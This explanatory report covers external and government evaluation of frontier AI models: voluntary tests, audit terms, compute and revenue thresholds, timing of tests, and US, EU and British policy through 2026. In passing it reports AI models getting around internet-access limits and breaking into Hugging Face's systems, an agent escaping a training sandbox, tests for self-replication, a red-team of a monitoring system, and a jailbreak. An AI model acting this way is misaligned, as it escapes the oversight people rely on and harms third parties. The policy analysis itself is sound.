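# Third-Party and Government Evaluation of AI Models as a Condition of Development or Release

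## What it means to make outside testing a condition

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, test them before selling them. Since 2023, governments and researchers have argued about whether outsiders should test them too, and whether developers should have to wait for the results. External evaluation is testing by a person or body other than the developer, such as a public agency, a company or a non-profit. A release condition is a rule that forbids a developer to release a model, or to develop it further, until the model has undergone or passed an external evaluation.

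### From training to release

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and the model picks up abilities that nobody chose for it, including knowledge of how to commit crimes. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller sets of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an ability fine-tuning seemed to remove can come back when a user finds the right wording, or when somebody fine-tunes the model again on a small number of new examples.

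The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly giving their most capable models safety-critical tasks and parts of their own AI research. In 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered this incident.

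The developer may then give access to a limited group, such as chosen customers or security researchers, and finally to everyone. Public release can mean offering an app, offering an interface that other companies' software can call, or letting anyone download the model's weights, which are the numbers that make it up.

Developers also run their own tests during development. They check whether the model could speed up the making of biological weapons or carry out a complex cyberattack, and whether it acts on its own in ways they did not intend. They also test the safeguards that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal rulebook that commits it to deploy only models that pass its safety tests. Other developers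 have adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks are much looser about outside testing and let the developer decide when it happens. Charnock and colleagues quote the current wording, under which Anthropic and Google DeepMind bring in external testers "as appropriate" and OpenAI does so "when available and feasible".

### The voluntary tests of 2023

Outside testing of frontier models began the same way. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that it had given the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to GPT-4. The center's staff looked for signs that the model could obtain servers, money and computing power on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. The versions they tried in preliminary experiments were ineffective at this, but had not been fine-tuned for the task. The team, then named ARC Evals and now METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), also tested models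 for Anthropic. *ARC Evals new report*, which announced the team's first public report on this work, called the exercise a pilot study.

Politicians took up the idea within months. In July the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to security testing carried out partly by independent experts. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that an accompanying document limited the commitments to models more powerful overall than the most advanced ones at the time, so they covered no model then on sale.

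In November Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where ten national governments, the European Union and ten companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that models are externally evaluated, both before and after release. A minister told the UK Parliament that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to do some of the testing. These arrangements were all voluntary, and the statement gave no government the power to hold a model back.

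### Evaluation, verification and audit

The vocabulary has always been loose. In *Assessing AI*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably. The confusion has practical effects. Some readers took METR's evaluations for much more than evaluations, and METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

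An evaluation measures something about a model, such as how well it finds flaws in software or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true. If a developer says its filters stop users from getting instructions for making a nerve agent, a verifier tries to get those instructions. An audit is a structured check of a model, or of the company behind it, against stated claims or standards. It may include many evaluations and also cover matters that testing the model would not reveal, such as who in the company can overrule a safety team.

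An audit that checks a developer's claims is rather different from one that applies outside standards. In *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Goodman (2024) notes that an audit of claims lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law already punishes companies for false claims. However, a developer can make such an audit easier to pass by claiming little. An audit against independent criteria avoids this problem but requires someone to write the criteria.

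### Three arrangements

If an evaluator finds that a new model gives a novice real help in growing a dangerous pathogen, what happens next depends on the arrangement under which the test took place.

When outside testing is only advisory, the findings go to the developer, and perhaps to a government or the public, and the developer decides what to do. All the tests of 2023 were advisory. Such tests can still change a decision, since a company that knows of a danger may fix it, and may do so faster if it fears publicity, but the company remains free to release the model.

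If a rule requires only that testing take place, the developer must get an outside evaluation before going ahead, but it may go ahead whatever the result. It could in principle release a model found to help with pathogens the next day, but it would do so knowingly, and regulators and courts could read the evaluation. Some recent rules make outside scrutiny compulsory in roughly this sense. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois statute requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois audit is mandatory, but it checks compliance with the statute and is scheduled by year rather than by release, so it is not a condition of release.

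If a model must pass testing, it cannot be released until the evaluator, or an authority relying on the evaluator, is satisfied. Goodman calls this mandatory pre-release certification and equates it with licensing. OpenAI told NTIA in 2023 that it favoured registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed a graded version, in which the restrictions on a model's deployment would match its assessed risk. If severe harm looked extremely unlikely, even allowing for substantial improvements to the model after release, frontier regulation would add no restrictions.

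A rule that a model must pass its tests requires much more of those tests than a rule that it must only be tested. Technical standards often explain how to measure a risk without stating how much of it is too much, and Goodman concludes that law or regulation has to set that limit. Errors also matter more when a model has to pass. A false negative, where a test misses a dangerous capability or behaviour the model has, then leads to official permission to develop or release the model, whereas it may only falsely reassure the developer if the testing is just for information.

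### Why outsiders

The case for outside testers starts with incentives, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model and has competitors close behind is a poor judge of whether to delay it. Goodman writes that self-evaluating entities may be more forgiving than outsiders. The engineering association IEEE, in its comment to NTIA, called self-certification of software a clear conflict of interest. Anthropic conceded that its own tests were insufficient because they relied on the decisions of single private companies, while food, medicine, cars and aircraft all face industry-wide safety standards and testing. An early version of METR's home page argued that if a model brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to build or release it cannot rest with the maker alone.

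*Frontier AI Regulation* cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 98% agreed at least somewhat that laboratories working towards general AI should undergo third-party audits and adversarial testing, and 94% that scrutiny should rise with a model's capabilities. The survey was small and shows what specialists thought in 2023, but it isn't evidence that audits find problems.

Better evidence comes from March 2026, when METR sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the tester found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. This suggests that a capable developer's own checks leave gaps that a newcomer can find fairly quickly, though one exercise does not prove that outsiders would always do as well. Some tests related to weapons also require classified knowledge,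 and Anthropic accepts that only certain governments can run them.

Casper and colleagues add that audits benefit both developers and the public. An audit allows scrutiny that keeping a model secret would prevent, with less risk of misuse than publishing it. It also lets a company show that it is careful.

Outside testers, however, don't know the model as well as its developer does. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, is difficult, and much of the skill is inside the AI companies. After the 2023 tests of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour had it known their approach in greater detail (quoted in Casper and colleagues). So outside testing seems strongest as an addition to the developer's own work, with some help from the developer's engineers. It is harder to say how much help an evaluator can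 accept and still be independent.

### Delay, cost, leaks and immature methods

The objections got their fullest hearing in the United States. In April 2023 NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 175 of them from organisations, and Goodman drew on them for the March 2024 report. The consultation covered all kinds of AI, including hiring software, so the complaints may not all apply to frontier models.

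One complaint, from the International Center for Law & Economics, was that licensing would delay new products and even the correction of errors in products already on sale. The delay to corrections is the more serious concern, because a rule that treated every altered version as a new model would hold up safety fixes along with all other changes. Start-up advocates added that a licence would protect established companies from competition.

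NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the chapter on compulsory testing, cites a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another commenter, the Certification Working Group, answered that this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. That seems right for frontier developers but may well be wrong for small firms, which is one reason most proposals for frontier testing leave small firms out. NTIA also lists ways to lower the cost, including a shared board to write audit standards and a rule allowing auditors to ask a company specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data.

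Leaks would harm the public as well as the company. An outsider with deep access could expose trade secrets or, worse, the model itself, which thieves could then run without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work on a developer's premises may also come across sensitive material by accident, but they think supervision, vetting and limits on what leaves the building can contain the risk.

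The most durable objection is that the methods were not ready. TechNet, an industry group, called compulsory third-party audits premature, and the software company Databricks told NTIA that there were too few mature auditors to support them. Some of these comments concerned bias in hiring or health insurance and have little bearing on tests for dangerous capabilities. But the research centre GovAI, which favoured compulsory audits, also found only a few people and organisations able to audit a cutting-edge model. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can also do harm by creating unjustified trust in a model, which reduces the scrutiny it would otherwise get. Immature methods are therefore a strong argument against requiring models to pass a test, but a much weaker one against requiring tests that only provide information.

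Goodman supported mandatory evaluation, with qualifications. The report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk models and systems as needed, in some cases before release. Goodman granted that the field could not yet audit every high-risk system and that some requirements might have to start late, but expected the requirement to make the field develop faster. That expectation was uncertain but reasonable, since few people will train as auditors if nobody is required to hire them.

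Anthropic published its own design in the same month. It expected that some form of third-party testing would eventually become a legal requirement for releasing a model widely, and it wanted a narrow set of tests applied only to the systems that use the most computing power. Companies would first run each system through a fast, broad, automated screen, tuned to avoid false negatives even if that meant more false alarms. A system that raised a concern would then get a slower examination, probably with human experts eliciting its abilities. Private firms, universities and governments would share the work, with governments handling national security. A model found to be dangerous might still be released, with some abilities removed or restricted to customers whose identity the company had checked.

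The design answers the complaints about cost and delay fairly well, since most models would clear the screen quickly. Its main weakness is that the developer runs the screen. If the screen misses a danger, no outside expert examines the model, so the scheme depends on someone auditing the company's testing as well as its models. Anthropic includes such audits in the regime but doesn't explain how they would work. It also acknowledges a problem that no later proposal has solved, which is that a test that is easy to administer may not measure safety, and one that measures it well may be too burdensome for small companies.

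### Three questions about any evaluator

In January 2024, two months before either of those documents, Casper and colleagues set out what would make an outside test trustworthy. They focused mainly on access. Evaluators of the leading models had mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading the replies, and they argue that serious scrutiny requires examining the model's inner workings and how the developer built it. In an appendix, they describe problems that better access would not solve. Evaluators may go easy on the companies that choose and pay them, the relevant standards are unclear, and evaluators apply their tools differently from one developer to the next. The paper raises three questions about any scheme of outside testing: what the evaluator may see, whether the evaluator is independent of the developer, and what standard the evaluator applies.

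## Which models are covered, and at what point they are tested

A covered model is one that a given rule applies to. Governments have used four criteria to decide which models to cover: how much computing power went into training the model, how close it comes to the best existing models, how much revenue its developer has, and how well the model scores on a test of one dangerous skill.

Although the reason for having a rule is that models may be dangerous, governments have mostly decided which models to cover by a quantity that the developer knows in advance, rather than by testing for dangerous skills. This is because people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By then somebody may have stolen or misused it.

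### Counting operations

That quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use it because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect guide to a model's ability. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) adds that a developer can calculate the number from its plans.

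An invented case, Model M, shows how the rules apply. A company with $300 million in annual revenue plans to train M, a general-purpose language model with 200 billion active parameters. Parameters are a model's weights, and the active ones are those that take part in processing any one piece of text. (In some designs most of the parameters sit idle at each step.) The company will train M on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameter afterwards. The estimate is

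6 × (2 × 10^11 parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so M would be a slightly larger training job.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. M exceeds this threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that M will cross it, and the Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. M would cross the threshold only after about 8.3 trillion tokens, some 42% of the way through the run, so the company should notify the Commission well before then.

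Two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above that threshold, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figure. M would need more than four times its planned compute to reach it. M could still reach it in New York, where the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs.

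Nobody has shown that danger begins at either number. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems, which suggests that the choice depends as much on how many developers to burden as on what their models can do.

### Rank, revenue and a classified benchmark

A model above the European figure is only presumed to meet the Act's test, which is whether its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. M's company could argue that M's do not by submitting actual or forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It would have a fair chance, since the best models of 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4. However, the company would bear the burden of proof, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. It also could not rely on M's safeguards, because the Commission treats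 safeguards as a way to manage a risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Comparing models with the leading ones keeps the rule current without new legislation, but a model's rank doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A model that could help a novice grow a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, when it might rank far below the best models.

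Revenue tests are meant to spare small firms. In both states, the heavier duties fall only on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators raised the figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. New York's first version used spending instead. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute, provided that one frontier model had cost them over $5 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change matters for start-ups funded by investors, because they can spend heavily on training while earning very little.

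If M's company trained a successor using more than 10^26 operations, New York would require it to publish a short report covering details such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The company would not have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk or state how far outside evaluators were involved. The RAISE Act also specifies civil penalties only for large developers.

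The US federal government has tried to test ability directly. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary. The main advantage of this approach is that a small model from a small company could in principle qualify, because compute and revenue play no part.

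The order leaves out biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control, and it covers only models that someone submits. The developer of M cannot look up the threshold, though it may ask the government to assess M during development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. This objection seems fair, even if the test questions have to stay secret.

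| Rule | What brings a model in | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | Covered, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
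| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified cyber benchmark, if the developer takes part | Unknown until tested |

### Cheap, altered and downloadable models

Compute thresholds become less effective over time. Fist and colleagues warned in 2023 that better training methods would steadily reduce the compute needed to build a model with dangerous capabilities. The Commission can adjust the European thresholds. California's legislators removed a similar power for the state's attorney general from their bill while considering it. Instead, the Department of Technology sends them recommendations each year.

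A company can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. If a competitor used M's answers to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the training would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth of M's training compute. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended law has no such clause.

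Specialised models mostly fall outside these rules, however dangerous they are, because the European and state laws cover only general-purpose models. Fist and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, so that it looked for molecules that harm the nervous system. It produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons.

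In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). For M that would be 8 × 10^24 operations. Removing a model's safeguards, or fine-tuning it to write code for cyberattacks, takes a tiny fraction of that. New York excludes companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These limits are reasonable for the thousands of firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but they mean that the original developer's evaluation is the only one most models will ever get.

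This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If M's company offered M only through its own servers, it could watch for misuse and restrict access when somebody found a new danger. Once it published the weights, it could do neither, and no regulator could recall the copies, so nobody could undo an evaluator's mistake in clearing M for release. The EU exempts some openly licensed models from part of its paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so M would remain covered.

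### The moment of testing

An evaluator could test a model before training, at intervals during it, before internal deployment, before release to a limited group, before public release, or after a major change. Early tests can prevent more harm, but the evaluator has less to examine.

Before training, there is no model to test, so an evaluator can only review a forecast and a plan. Fist and colleagues wrote that no existing method could reliably establish whether a planned model would have a given dangerous capability. Belfield suggests borrowing the safety case from nuclear power, where operators must submit a structured argument that a plant is acceptably safe. An AI developer would set out the abilities it expected the model to have, how it would protect the weights from theft, and which tests it would run and when.

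During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. M's company could give evaluators a checkpoint after 5, 10 and 15 trillion tokens. Evaluators can test a checkpoint directly, but it has not yet had the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, so a low score may mean only that the evaluator did not find the right way to use it.

Internal deployment brings different dangers from sale to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore separates three stages. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). When staff begin to use the models, it tests their alignment and watches their behaviour closely. When customers begin to use them, it guards against misuse at scale. Even a test before internal deployment can come too late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants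 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox.

American rules concentrate on the later stages. Executive Order 14409 offers the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, so the examination would come before limited release. Fist and colleagues recommended this kind of staged release because a small group of trusted users may find problems before a model reaches everyone. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish their report before or at deployment, which it defines as making a model available to others. For internal use, large developers instead send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months. The summary gives officials some information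 but doesn't require anyone outside the company to test the model.

The last stage of testing comes after a major change to a model, so it depends on what counts as major. The Commission treats everything a developer later does to a model as part of the same model's life and expects the developer to assess the risks throughout. New York requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but lets large developers write their own criteria for when a modification is substantial. If a model has already been approved, a separate question is whether that approval should remain valid after a change.

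For a model like M, which its developer plans to sell as soon as possible, a test before limited release would probably catch most of the risk of misuse. But if a company first uses a new model for its own research, the test has to come before that use begins.

### Conditions on development

A condition on release is relatively easy to enforce because a company cannot sell a model in secret. A condition on development also requires a way to detect secret training, a standard that evaluators can apply to an unfinished model, and somebody with the authority to stop the work.

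Belfield traces the practice of basing scrutiny on compute to two 2023 papers, *Frontier AI Regulation* and one by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks. In July 2023, Fist and colleagues asked Congress for a regulator that could enforce minimum standards for developing frontier models as well as deploying them. They also wanted the government to track data centres capable of training such models, and the data centres to check the identity of customers who bought large amounts of compute.

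Belfield's own plan would phase in its requirements. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before starting, possibly one by independent auditors, and eventually the regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. To detect hidden training, auditors would receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres were using their chips. They might also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Governments could enforce these rules by denying advanced chips to companies that refused to take part. Finally, regulators would have to authorise deployment on the basis of independent tests.

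New York has already enacted a very weak condition on development, which doesn't require an evaluator to test anything. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The company must also pay its share of the regulator's costs.

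One objection to testing during training is the delay. If M's training took 90 days and an evaluator needed two weeks at each of three checkpoints, a rule that paused training for every test would add six weeks, during which the company would be paying for idle chips. A better rule would let training continue while the evaluator tested the saved copy, and stop it only if the result was bad. The burden also depends on the compute threshold. Belfield notes that only a few companies can carry out a run of 10^26 operations, and only once or twice a year. At the European threshold, however, a company the size of M's would have to comply.

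The scheme also depends on frontier training needing huge, visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that the case would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such data centres unnecessary. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI raised a larger difficulty in an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Checking a few very large training runs needs much less surveillance than preventing all of them, but a country that imposed checks alone would still slow its own companies while foreign ones carried on. Current US federal policy also conflicts with the scheme, since the June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of development or release.

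### Limits on capability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on evolving limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They also argue that the rules must be shared, because careful companies would otherwise fall behind.

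One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) cites OpenAI figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5's loss and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely choices to about 2.1.

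The proposal lacks most of what a rule needs. Constantin notes that it does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. In a 2026 commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism is fair for the November text, under which the companies could end up judging their own demonstrations, but the principle would impose a real limit if a company had to demonstrate its safeguards to a sceptical outsider.

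Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, which The Rupture Brief reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

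Loss and compute each miss gains that the other can capture. If M's developer found a more efficient training method, M's loss would fall while its count of operations stayed the same. If the developer then used much more compute for reinforcement learning, the count would rise, but the loss would not reflect the gain in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a commenter from METR who considered perplexity much better than compute alone because so much recent progress has come from efficiency. A rule that combined both measures with direct tests of dangerous abilities would be harder to evade than a rule that used only one of the three.

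A practical obstacle is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a score of 0.8 at Anthropic. An outside body could test every developer's models on the same secret text, provided the developers gave it access to unreleased models. The two OpenAI essays name no such body, but Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators who work inside the companies.

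## Governments as testers: the United States, Britain, the European Union and China

Governments that test AI models differ most in whether a developer can refuse. China requires an assessment before a company offers a model to the public. The European Union can demand access to a model, but developers do not need its approval to release one. Britain and, officially, the United States depend on the developer's consent, although in June 2026 the United States forced one company to withdraw two models after release.

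### CAISI and its agreements

The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he kept the testing and said CAISI would check that commercial systems remained secure.

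CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It cannot require developers to hand over models, so it relies on agreements with them. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with some of those developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

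CAISI has been more open about foreign models. In a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised CAISI for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities. CAISI needs no agreement to do such work when a Chinese company has published a model's weights, because it can download them.

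### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House began drafting an executive order on AI testing. CyberScoop reported in May that the draft gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test each new frontier model. President Trump postponed the order hours before its planned announcement. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, allows the government up to 30 days.

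The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the scheme. NIST, which houses the only federal body with a record of testing frontier models for the public, is just one of the offices they must consult.

A developer that takes part can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next and would use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government's 30 days end when those partners receive the model. If Model M qualified and its company planned to give it to partners on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might not get it until weeks after the partners did.

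The order provides no new money and does not say which organisation will do the technical work. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to attackers. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their test results.

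On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Those reports were the public's main source of information about federal testing. The reported instruction did not stop the testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, described a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. In a letter released on 30 June, Senator Budd asked the national cyber director and the president's science adviser to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

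### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic an export control directive that suspended access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of the authority in this way. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

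The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company had watched a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

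Anthropic also said that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. If this is right, the government helped to test the model, let it go on sale, and then acted on a narrower weakness of a kind that Anthropic had said would remain. But this account comes from a company that lost a product in the dispute, and the government published no finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal was justified or an overreaction.

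Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Talks over measures against misuse followed, and MeriTalk reported that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 27 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that both models were back the next day.

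### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

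OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected to be limited to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI's announcement described the arrangement more mildly, saying that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

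Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced the news on social media with the words "Bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the return of Fable 5 reported that by then Anthropic and OpenAI were each pressing the administration to set out a written process for reviewing new models, because they disliked case-by-case decisions.

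### A framework nobody may read

The administration wrote down a process but kept the document secret. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete, but did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day White House staff went through it with invited companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details. Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that other developers, and researchers and allied governments outside the process, would have to guess what was in it.

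Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios quoted in another *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, officials would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

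Two reported details weaken the scheme considerably. First, the framework leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Regulators cannot recall these models once released, so early testing would be most valuable for them. Second, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Evaluators learn more about the final product that way, but the developer may already have been using the model internally for months. The company behind Model M would probably be excluded, since Axios' sources expected the scheme to leave out many firms with less advanced systems.

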